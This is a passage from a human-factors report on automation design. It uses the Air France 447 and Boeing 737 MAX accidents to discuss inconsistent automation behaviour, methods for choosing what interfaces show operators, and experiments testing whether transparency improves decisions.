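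On this flight the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. A pilot trying to learn from the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

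The BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover the aircraft by the time the stall warning began switching on and off. But the rule that caused this switching may have done some harm earlier. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot's inputs should have kept the warning on for several seconds, but it sounded only briefly because some of the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. The BEA believes these short bursts may have led the crew to doubt the warning. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, which suggests the problem was not limited to these pilots.

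A third inconsistency concerned the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer. After the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, the crew had to press a button to restore either one, but the crossbars disappeared and reappeared on their own several times, sometimes in a different mode. Their return implied that their guidance was valid again. At one point they displayed a nose-up command while the stall warning was sounding. The BEA could not establish whether the pilot followed the crossbars, but thought they had probably influenced him.

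The BEA's recommendations to regulators cover all four design options:

| Difference on the A330 | What the BEA recommended | Design option |
|---|---|---|
| The stall warning stops when measured speeds are very low | Review when the warning should work | Make it uniform |
| The angle of attack triggers the warning, but pilots cannot see it | Evaluate requiring an angle-of-attack indicator | Make the boundary visible |
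| The flight director returns by itself, unlike the autopilot | Review when the crew should have to re-engage it | Require consent |
| The computers reject the airspeeds without saying so | Study a dedicated warning | Announce it |

The case for requiring the crew's consent is particularly good here. The BEA argued that requiring a button press to bring back the flight director would make it consistent with the autopilot and prompt the crew to check its mode. Crews would lose little if the crossbars stayed off for a few more seconds, since the procedure for unreliable airspeed already told them to switch the crossbars off.

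A designer could replace the stall warning's 60-knot rule without causing constant false alarms. Once the warning had sounded in flight, the system could keep it on until a valid reading showed that the angle of attack was safe. Invalid data would then no longer stop the warning and suggest that the stall had ended. The change would need testing for new problems, such as a failed sensor keeping the warning on indefinitely.

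None of these changes would necessarily have saved the flight. The BEA also blamed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, the pilots' surprise and the breakdown of their teamwork. But the accident shows that designers have to check for consistency when sensors fail, as well as when they work.

### The 737 MAX: uniform handling through a hidden function

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. Its tests and analysis indicated that the engines would change how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, so it made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, a function that Skraaning and colleagues classify as a see-through design. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first of two fatal crashes, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Boeing had to meet a certification requirement that the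 pitch controls not become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, and it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots would need no simulator training to move between them.

This aim was reasonable in itself. A pilot who flies both aircraft benefits if the same pull on the control column has the same effect in each. The A330's stall warning also varies internally so that it always means the same thing to the pilot.

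MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle tends to push the nose up or down. It could act only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. It activated when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, using a reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the pilot moved the stabiliser back with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS reset, and it pushed the nose down again if the reading was still high five seconds later. Boeing originally limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after low-speed flight tests. At that limit, two uncorrected activations could bring the stabiliser to its full nose-down position.

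Adding MCAS required Boeing to change another behaviour that pilots knew. On the 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active. Barshi, Degani and colleagues modelled the result as a state machine in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Pulling back stops the stabiliser if the autopilot is moving it nose-down, but has no effect on it if MCAS is. A pilot who doesn't know which system is moving the stabiliser therefore cannot predict what pulling back will do, even though the designer can.

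Boeing had therefore made the relationship between pulling the column and the aircraft's response near a stall uniform by making another relationship irregular. MCAS would have passed an audit that checked only whether the MAX handled like the NG.

Boeing also decided not to tell pilots about MCAS. In discussions that began in March 2016, it proposed leaving the system out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from the NG, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that an existing procedure would deal with a malfunction. That procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously. A malfunctioning MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped when the pilot corrected it and then started again, so it didn't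 look like a typical runaway.

The aircraft also lacked the message "AOA DISAGREE", which should have appeared whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The message was standard on new 737 NGs, and Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX. But the software delivered to Boeing showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Pilots who had learned on the NG to expect the message could have taken its absence as evidence that the sensors agreed.

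On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated twelve times before the crew switched off the electric trim, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the problem began. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain repeatedly used the trim switches to undo MCAS's changes, but did not tell the first officer he was doing so. After 21 activations, by Barshi and colleagues' count, he handed over control. The first officer did not trim enough, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

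KNKT concluded that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. This is very plausible, but the flights do not show that knowledge alone would have been enough. The crew that landed safely did not know about MCAS either, but an engineer had told them that the sensor had just been replaced, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond to the fault, and Barshi and colleagues write that this crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed its training in disabling it.

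Investigators disagree about that second crash. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed repeated MCAS inputs caused by faulty sensor data, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings*. The NTSB (2022) unusually published its own comments after the bureau left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2023) later said its comments had criticised the investigation for paying too little attention to human performance. Both explanations could be right. Barshi and colleagues point out that in both accidents the confusion began before MCAS activated. On the Lion Air flight, a stall warning was already shaking the captain's control column and the displays were showing conflicting airspeeds and altitudes.

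Barshi and colleagues propose making the difference visible through a prominent mode display, an alert or training. These remedies would help a crew tell MCAS from the autopilot, but they would not have addressed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, which allowed a single fault to activate it repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing had classified unintended activation as a "major" hazard, a category that did not require a second sensor. KNKT criticised this classification because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and trim away the force on the column. Both Lion Air crews instead first pulled back on the column and did not consistently trim afterwards.

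### Driver assistance: boundaries in the road and the weather

Aircraft designers can list their flight-control laws, but the designers of a driver-assistance system may not know exactly when its behaviour will change. Fog, low sun, faded lane markings and the layout of a junction may all affect it.

BlueCruise's reported cutoff at 62 miles per hour is unusually simple to detect, because the car always measures its own speed. Ford could announce the cutoff, although drivers would soon ignore a message that appeared every time the car passed 62. Drivers can see their speed, but a speedometer doesn't show that the car has stopped responding to stationary vehicles. Whether or not the cutoff contributed to the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the overreliance that the NTSB found there is what one would expect if a system handles most of a journey well and doesn't show what it will ignore.

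Weather is harder to deal with. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which also requires a supervising driver, after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. A central issue was whether the software could detect and respond appropriately to poor visibility. If a system cannot detect that its cameras are performing badly, it cannot announce the problem or request consent, so the designer has to restrict where and when it operates. The designer could, for example, prevent it from engaging when a separate sensor or a weather service reports fog, even though the cameras would sometimes have coped.

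### Does regular behaviour make operators inattentive?

The main objection to universality is that operators stop watching a system that never surprises them. The classic evidence is an experiment published in 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In a simple flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. Participants also had to catch any abnormal reading that the automation missed.

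The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at 87.5 percent in one group and about 56 percent in another. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected only about a third of the automation's failures, while those with variable reliability detected about four-fifths. In a second experiment, people monitored the gauges well when that was their only task. This suggests that participants in the first experiment were shifting their attention to the manual tasks, which is sensible when the automation seems steady.

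Later experiments with similar tasks found the same weakness. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, but participants still monitored them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. Bailey and Scerbo reported in 2007 that people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. These results show that dependable automation can make people less attentive, but the size of the effect may differ in working systems. Automation that missed one fault in eight would never be used in an airliner, and a pilot may go through a career without seeing a particular system fail.

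The experiment is also weaker evidence against universality than it appears, because constant reliability is different from consistent function. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how often the automation failed, but not what it was supposed to do or the rules it followed. Even in the constant-reliability groups, the automation corrected some abnormal readings and missed others for no reason participants could see, so neither kind of automation was universal by the definition used here.

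A system can also follow a consistent rule while its reliability varies. If a car always ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed, the share of hazards it handles will differ between a quiet country road and a motorway with queues. Its driver might learn to watch closely where the system is weak. To test this, an experiment would have to compare automation that fails under a rule participants can learn with automation that fails equally often at random, and measure participants' predictions and monitoring. The 1993 experiment did not make that comparison.

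Even if universality reduces attention, irregular behaviour would be a poor remedy, because it would keep operators alert by giving them more failures to catch, and they would miss some. It is better to hand the task back to operators from time to time, on a schedule they know. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy found that people who did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better at catching automation failures afterwards. It is uncertain how long such benefits last. Gawron describes a 1991 study of 24 students in which adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the operator's workload, improved performance significantly only in the early trials.

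### A procedure for a single inconsistency

A designer can take each item on the list through the following steps.

1. Write down the rule that the operator will probably learn, and the exception to it, in terms of what the operator does and sees. Include what happens when a sensor fails or gives a false reading.
2. Find out what the exception achieves. If nobody can name a benefit, remove it.
3. If there is a benefit, estimate how much performance a uniform version would lose, and compare this with the harm that could follow if an operator forgot the exception. Assume that the operator is busy and does the most natural thing first, as the Lion Air pilots did when they pulled back on the column. Where the harm is greater, make the behaviour uniform.
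4. If the exception stays, look for a boundary that coincides with something the operator already does or notices, and teach what changes there.
5. If the change can safely wait, require consent. This suits functions that are returning after a fault, such as the A330's flight director.
6. If it cannot wait, announce it, and test the announcement together with the other alarms that the same fault would set off. If the system cannot reliably detect the boundary, restrict its use to conditions that are clearly on the safe side.
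7. Search the revised design again. Any of these changes can create a new exception, as disabling the column cutout did on the 737 MAX.

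## Choosing what the interface must show

A designer who keeps an irregularity and announces it still has to decide what else the operator should see. The Air France 447 accident showed that adding messages is not enough. Designers have three main ways to choose a display's content. They can work out the minimum information the operator needs for a particular task, answer the questions an operator is likely to ask about the automation, or show the physical constraints of the process the automation controls.

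### Deriving the minimum from the task

In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) ask whether a display gives the operator enough information about a machine to perform a specified task without ambiguity. They compare the machine's real behaviour with a "user model", the operator's mental model written as a state machine. Rushby's model checking also compared two state machines, to look for surprises. Degani and colleagues want to derive the display as well.

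How much the interface must show depends on the task. In one example, a button always brings a machine to the same final state, but a hidden condition determines the route. An operator who only has to reach the final state can ignore the condition, but one who has to get there by a particular route must know whether it is true before pressing the button. The display then has to show the condition, and the operator has to know that the condition exists and what it means.

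A display and user model are adequate for a task if they meet two requirements:

1. No transition of the machine is missing from the model. The model can be simpler than the machine and can group several events under one name, but the machine must never do something observable that the model has no place for.
2. No ambiguity remains that matters to the task. If two states of the machine look the same to the operator, the same event must not have results that differ in a way the task cares about.

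For a display that updates after every event, the second requirement can be written as

if s and t look the same, then T(next(s, e)) = T(next(t, e)) for every event e

Here s and t are states of the machine, next(s, e) is the state that follows s after event e, and T sorts states into the categories that matter to the task, such as safe and dangerous. Byrnes and Sturton's test for inconsistent behaviour was stricter because it required the next mode itself to be the same, whereas this one allows hidden differences if they are harmless.

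A machine with four states and two buttons shows how to derive a display from these requirements. It simplifies an example by Degani and colleagues, which has a third button that is always safe. The machine starts in state 1, and the operator must keep it out of state 4, which is dangerous.

| Current state | Button α leads to | Button β leads to | Safe button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (danger) | 2 | β |
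| 2 | 3 | 4 (danger) | α |
| 3 | 2 | 4 (danger) | α |

The designer begins with the simplest possible display, which shows only "safe" (states 1, 2 and 3) or "danger" (state 4). This fails the second requirement, because pressing α is dangerous in state 1 but harmless in states 2 and 3. The display therefore has to distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3.

The designer then checks the new groups in the same way. Button α moves the machine back and forth between states 2 and 3, and button β leads from either of them to state 4. The operator should do the same thing in both states, so the display does not need to distinguish them. A single light is enough to guide the operator while the machine is safe. When the light is off, the machine is in state 1 and the operator may press only β. When the light is on, the operator may press only α.

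A second light that distinguished state 2 from state 3 would change every time the operator pressed α, but it would not help the operator stay safe. If the task also required finishing in state 3, the operator would need that light.

An operator with a perfect memory could run this small machine without a display. It always starts in state 1 and changes state only when the operator presses a button, so the operator would always know which button was safe. Real automation also changes state without a command, as the MD-88's autopilot did when it began to level off, so operators cannot track its state just by remembering their own actions.

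### An altitude that no display shows

Degani and colleagues applied their method to the autopilot of a modern airliner, after working out how the autopilot behaves through extensive simulator flights. The pilot sets a target altitude with a dial and selects a way of climbing or descending. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs or descends at a chosen rate. Near the target, the autopilot automatically enters a capture mode and levels the aircraft off. For this task, the pilot must be able to tell at every moment whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the altitude on the dial.

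The first difficulty arises in vertical speed mode. If the pilot of a climbing aircraft turns the dial to an altitude below the aircraft, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude at which to level off. Pilots call this "killing the capture". The mode display shows "Vertical Speed" whether or not the aircraft will level off. The pilot can work this out by comparing the dial with the current altitude, but Degani and colleagues write that many pilots do not know this rule and have been surprised when the aircraft kept climbing.

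In capture mode, the outcome depends instead on the altitude at which the autopilot began to level off. If the pilot of a climbing aircraft sets a new target above that altitude, the autopilot will capture it, even if the aircraft has already passed it. If the new target is below that altitude, the autopilot will not capture it and the aircraft will climb without limit. No display on the aircraft shows the altitude at which levelling-off began.

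Pilots cannot easily estimate this altitude either, because it depends on how fast the aircraft was climbing. The autopilot starts to level off when

e + (r × |r|) / (2 × N × g) = 0

where e is the difference between the target and the current altitude, r is the rate at which that difference is changing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and N is the acceleration used to level off, as a multiple of g. For an aircraft climbing at speed v, levelling-off therefore begins at a distance of v² / (2 × N × g) below the target. Degani and colleagues do not give a value for N. If it is 0.05, the autopilot begins about 345 feet before the target at 2,000 feet per minute, and about 1,380 feet before it at 4,000. Doubling the climb rate makes the distance four times as long.

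Suppose two aircraft are climbing to 10,000 feet, one at 2,000 feet per minute and the other at 4,000. The slower one begins to level off at about 9,655 feet and the faster one at about 8,620. If both slow down at the constant rate assumed here, they pass 9,700 feet at the same vertical speed, about 1,865 feet per minute. At that moment both pilots turn the dial to 9,000 feet. The aircraft that had been climbing faster will capture 9,000 feet, which is above the altitude at which it began to level off. The other will climb without limit. The autopilot follows one fixed rule, but its behaviour is not universal from the pilot's seat, because both pilots saw the same mode, altitude and vertical speed and did the same thing, yet got opposite results.

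The manufacturer's training manuals gave a different rule, that setting any altitude the aircraft has already passed cancels the capture. This is true of the slower aircraft in this example but false of the faster one. When Degani and colleagues combined a model based on the manuals with their model of the autopilot, they found two ambiguities. One arises when the pilot turns the altitude dial during a capture, and the other when the pilot moves the vertical speed wheel while the autopilot is holding an altitude with vertical speed mode armed.

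They also found a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from a crew using this autopilot. The aircraft was climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered capture mode when the first officer set the new altitude, so the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, by then 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 27,000 feet would have taken about five minutes.

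The incident is good evidence that the display was inadequate, probably because "Vertical Speed" looks the same with and without a limit. Different labels for these two conditions would have given the crew a better chance of noticing that the capture had been lost. The hidden altitude was probably not the problem, because the new target was far below both the aircraft and any plausible altitude at which it could have begun to level off. Even the rule in the manuals was enough to predict the loss correctly.

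The hidden altitude needs a separate remedy. A designer could mark it on the altitude scale, but pilots would need training to understand the mark. It might be better to remove the irregularity. Degani and colleagues take the machine's behaviour as given, but the same autopilot already has a more uniform rule in its Change Level mode, where the aircraft goes to whatever altitude the pilot sets, above or below. That rule stops applying once the autopilot enters capture mode. If it also applied during captures, pilots would not need to know where levelling-off began.

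Deriving a minimal display works well for mode logic, where the states are few enough to list and the task is clear. But such a display omits anything the operator doesn't need while the machine works as modelled. Suppose a fault in the four-state machine made α lead from state 3 to state 4. The display does not distinguish state 3 from state 2, so the operator would get no warning. This is a serious drawback when the operator's main job is handling faults.

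### Answering the operator's questions

Some automation is too complex to describe with a state model that an operator could use. For example, a system that plans routes for a group of unmanned vehicles might produce a different plan every time, and the operator needs to judge each one. Designers usually provide the information that people want when they evaluate someone else's proposal.

The most common version comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) present the SAT model, which has three levels of information about an automated agent. The levels correspond loosely to Endsley's perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. The last column of this table applies the levels to the autopilot in Norman's fuel leak, with invented figures.

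| SAT level | What the interface shows | The autopilot during the fuel leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Holding the wings level, with the control wheel turned to the right |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | The aircraft keeps tending to roll left, and the correction is at 70 percent of its limit |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty | The correction will reach its limit in 5 to 9 minutes |

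One of the interfaces that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed is for an autonomous member of an infantry squad. It shows the agent's current resources, its priorities while following the squad, the expected effect on its future resources, and the uncertainty in this information.

A display does not have to include all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that in an urgent situation, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Their model differs in this respect from Endsley's, in which each level builds on the one below.

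Lee and See's categories of purpose, process and performance provide a second set of questions. Chen and colleagues, who drew on these categories for their own model, illustrate them with an unmanned vehicle. The operator should know what the vehicle is for, such as detecting threats along a route (purpose), and whether its algorithm only monitors an area or can identify threats within a certain distance (process). The operator should also know that the vehicle is unreliable in some kinds of terrain but can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer (performance). In 2012 John Lee proposed that interfaces also show the history of all three in a simplified form, such as an integrated graphic.

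The two sets overlap, but SAT mostly describes what the agent is doing now, while Lee and See's questions also cover what it is generally good for. An operator may need both, because a forecast that a route has a 90 percent chance of success is hard to use without knowing how often such forecasts have been right. Information about a lack of universality also belongs naturally with performance information. An operator who knows in which terrain the vehicle does badly can trust it less there, as resolution requires.

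Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a system is unreliable, showing more about it should make the operator trust it less. An explanation that raises trust even when the advice is wrong does not meet this standard.

The main weakness of this approach is that it names levels of information without specifying what belongs in each. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that eight of the 17 experiments they reviewed used the SAT model, but they cite an earlier review which found that researchers disagreed about what kind of information belonged at which level. Two displays described as providing "level 2" may therefore have little in common, which also makes the trials in "Testing whether added transparency improves operators' decisions" harder to compare. By contrast, two analysts who applied Degani and colleagues' method to the same machine and task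 should arrive at the same distinctions.

Another weakness is that the automation reports on itself. If its sensor readings or its model of the situation are wrong, the reasons and forecasts it displays will probably be wrong too. The uncertainty shown at level 3 helps only if the system can estimate its own uncertainty (see "Measuring trust and matching it to what the system can do"). In the fuel leak, the autopilot could have reported that it was correcting more and more, but it could have reported that the aircraft was losing fuel only if its designers had connected it to the fuel system and programmed it to look for leaks.

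### Showing the constraints of the process

Ecological interface design shows the operator the process that the automation controls, including the physical relationships that should hold within it. Vicente and Rasmussen set out the theory in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). It grew out of nuclear safety work at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents had indicated that accident-causing errors arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated.

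Designers of control rooms usually chose a set of possible faults and worked out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this cannot work for a fault nobody thought of, so they start from normal operation instead. A working system obeys certain constraints, some imposed by laws of nature and others by how engineers built it. A fault breaks at least one of them. If the display shows every variable in each constraint, the operator can notice the break without knowing the fault in advance.

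If a tank receives 10 litres of water per second and releases 7, its contents should grow by 3 litres per second. If the level stays constant, either water is escaping or a measurement is wrong. An operator who sees only the level has no reason to suspect a problem, because a steady level looks normal. In an earlier paper, Vicente and Rasmussen criticised the usual practice of giving each sensor its own indicator, which leaves operators to work out such relationships in their heads.

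The same reasoning applies to the fuel leak. The fuel in the tanks should fall by the amount the engines burn, and the level in a tank that feeds no engine should not fall at all. A display that compared the drop in fuel with the amount burned would have shown fuel disappearing. Its designer would not have needed to anticipate a leak in that wing or to connect the fuel gauges to the autopilot.

To find the constraints, the designer describes the system at several levels of abstraction. For industrial processes, Vicente and Rasmussen use five:

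| Level | What it describes | Example for a heated water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Supply enough water at the right temperature |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | Water in, water out and water stored must balance, and so must heat |
| Generalised function | Basic functions | Pumping, storing, heating |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | The pump's setting, the valve's opening, the heater's power |
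| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the valve is and what it looks like |

Each level provides the means to achieve the level above it. An operator can find that a purpose is failing, identify the function responsible, and then examine only the components that serve it. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to repairing a television, where a technician who has traced the fault to the power supply can ignore every part unrelated to power.

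The form of the display matters too, because people recognise patterns faster and with less effort than they calculate. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much, because some were extreme errors. In the tank display, a designer could join a bar for inflow to a bar for outflow with a line that is horizontal only when the two are equal, so that the operator could see an imbalance without subtracting. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising too far from such experiments, since perception is not always better than analysis.

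They tested the added information on DURESS, a simulated process with two water reservoirs. One interface showed only the settings of the components and the variables the system was meant to control. The other also showed the functional variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and "theoretical experts" watched 25- to 30-second recordings of the system working normally, operating with a single fault, or behaving randomly in violation of physical laws. After each recording, participants tried to recall the final values and diagnose the state of the system. To make the situations unfamiliar, the experimenters gave them one session to get used to each interface, no training in diagnosis and no feedback.

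People diagnosed the system better with the functional information, but mainly the experts benefited. Diagnostic accuracy correlated with memory for the functional variables, but not significantly with memory for the physical ones. People also remembered the functional variables better with the fuller interface, whether the system was normal or faulty. They remembered less when the system behaved randomly, even though the interface looked the same, which suggests that more attractive graphics alone did not produce the better memory.

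The experiment supports showing functional information to people who understand the process. It gives much less reason to expect the same benefit for people who don't, and Vicente and Rasmussen planned a further study in which novices would practise extensively. Their account gives no sample size or scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Participants also watched a recording for half a minute, which differs greatly from supervising a plant for a whole shift.

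Designers have since used the approach outside process control. van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, review its use for drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers. In air traffic control, automation may recommend a way to keep aircraft apart, and the controller has to judge whether to accept it. Unreliable data can make this advice wrong, so Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, used the method to help controllers find faults in it. A related conference paper, *Ecological Interface Design* (2016), reports that one feature of such a display improved the detection of sensor failures, especially in complex traffic. An explanation from the automation is least useful when sensors fail, because it relies on the same faulty data as the advice.

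Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers cannot display a constraint they do not know about, and that existing sensors cannot measure some important variables, although engineers can sometimes calculate them. They add that sensors are noisy, so the data never fit the constraints exactly. If the flow meters on the tank can be wrong by half a litre per second, a leak of 0.3 litres per second will look like ordinary error.

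The method is also poor at revealing the automation's own rules. The altitude at which the airliner's autopilot began to level off matters only because a programmer wrote it into the software, so a display could fully describe the aircraft's physical state, including its height, speed and energy, without showing that altitude.

### Effort, clutter and dependence on a correct model

| | Minimum for the task | Operator's questions | Constraints of the process |
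|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering effort** | A full state model and an exact statement of the task | Automation that can report its goals, reasons and forecasts | An analysis of the process at several levels, and sensors for the variables in each constraint |
| **Clutter** | Least | Grows with each added level | Potentially the most, although graphics can combine variables |
| **Fails when** | The machine departs from its model, or the operator has a task that the analyst left out | The automation misreads the situation | The designers do not know a constraint or cannot measure it |
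| **Best suited to** | Mode logic | Plans and advice that an operator can reject | Physical processes in which unforeseen faults are the main danger |

Vicente and Rasmussen reached a similar conclusion when they compared their hierarchy with the operator function model, which selects data according to the operator's tasks. They thought the task-based model would probably be more useful where work follows set procedures, and their own where unanticipated events threaten safety. Flying an airliner involves both, so its designers could derive the mode display from a state model and use physical constraints for the fuel and engine displays.

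Clutter depends on how a display is organised as well as on how much it contains. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a Qantas Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure after leaving Singapore on 4 November 2010. Debris damaged many of its systems, including the hydraulics, electrical supply, brakes and fuel system. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts, which often directed them to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. They could not plan the landing until they set the list of alerts aside and asked what still worked. They then landed successfully.

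In Vicente and Rasmussen's terms, the crew shifted from thinking about components to thinking about functions. They had plenty of information about failed parts, but had to work out for themselves whether the aircraft could still steer, slow down and stop. A display organised by function might have saved them time, although how much is unclear from one case. To build it, engineers would have had to work out in advance how each function depended on the damaged parts.

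Another way to reduce clutter is to adapt the display to the operator's needs. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships and their remote operators. They propose an interface that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains, and when, to prevent overload.

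Software that withholds explanations at bad moments could help an overloaded operator, but it would make the display less universal. An operator who saw no explanation would not know whether there was nothing to explain or the software had withheld it. The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message on the Boeing 737 MAX was ambiguous in a similar way. A designer can limit the problem by letting only the explanations vary. The distinctions that the operator needs to predict the machine's behavior, such as whether a climb has a limit, should stay on the display at all times and in the same place.

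## Testing whether added transparency improves operators' decisions

A more informative display may not improve operators' decisions, because they may ignore the added information or treat it as another reason to agree with the automation. Researchers test this by giving people the same automation with less and more informative displays and comparing their decisions. People generally make better decisions with the more informative display, but the size of the benefit depends on which decisions the researchers count.

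### How a trial works

A group at the University of Western Australia that includes Shayne Loft has run a series of experiments in which participants choose an uninhabited vehicle for a military mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants have 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. They compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, weight each factor as the mission specifies, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and recommends one vehicle, which the participant can accept or reject.

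The low-transparency display shows how much weight the aid gives to each capability, which corresponds roughly to level 1 of the SAT model. The high-transparency display covers all three levels. It also shows which vehicle the aid rates higher on each capability, with a bar chart of how it calculated each score. The aid makes mistakes when it overlooks a relevant condition or gets its effect wrong. On the high-transparency display, an overlooked condition leaves a gap where its symbol should be, so a careful participant can catch the mistake. The aid also makes some harmless mistakes that don't change its recommendation, so that participants can't simply reject the recommendation whenever they notice an error.

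The test needs to include wrong recommendations, because if the aid were always right, any display that made operators more inclined to agree with it would look like an improvement. For the same reason, higher ratings of trust or usability do not show that a display improves decisions.

### Acceptance, rejection and total accuracy

Researchers usually measure the share of correct advice that people accept (the hit rate) and the share of wrong advice that they reject (the correct rejection rate). A hypothetical example shows why a trial should report both. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and researchers average the results of many operators who use it with both a plain display and a fuller one.

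| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 73.6 of 80 (92%) |
| Correct advice rejected (disuse) | 12 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 8 | 8 |
| **Right decisions out of 100** | **80** | **85.6** |

Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 85.6 percent, but only because operators accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. They still follow eight wrong recommendations. The value of the gain depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The number of errors falls by 28 percent, but if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, total harm falls by only 6 percent.

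An operator who accepted every recommendation without looking would be right 80 percent of the time, the same as the operators with the plain display. But that operator would follow 20 wrong recommendations rather than eight, a difference that would not appear in a trial that reported only total accuracy.

Many of these trials also use two measures from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. If H is the share of correct advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

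d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 85 percent becomes about 1.04. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Bias, c, is negative when they lean towards agreeing.

In the example, d′ rises from 1.29 to 1.66 and c falls from −0.39 to −0.58, so the operators have become better at telling good advice from bad, but also readier to agree. Their greater readiness to agree cancelled the improvement in rejecting wrong advice. If their sensitivity alone had improved, they would have accepted about 89 percent of the correct advice, rejected about 67 percent of the wrong advice, and followed 6.6 wrong recommendations instead of eight.

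Their greater agreement may have been reasonable, since it makes sense to lean towards acceptance when four-fifths of the advice is correct and both errors are equally serious. With a d′ of 1.66, these operators would be most accurate, at about 86.1 percent, if they rejected only half of the wrong advice. Greater agreement becomes a problem when accepting wrong advice is the more dangerous error, as it often is when an operator's job is to catch the automation's mistakes.

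### Seventeen experiments on transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles and kept 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, and only one came from the nuclear industry. In six experiments participants responded to the automation's proposals, and in five they supervised it and stepped in when necessary. In the other six they only monitored it, so those experiments can show whether people understood the automation better, but not whether they would have made better decisions about when to overrule it.

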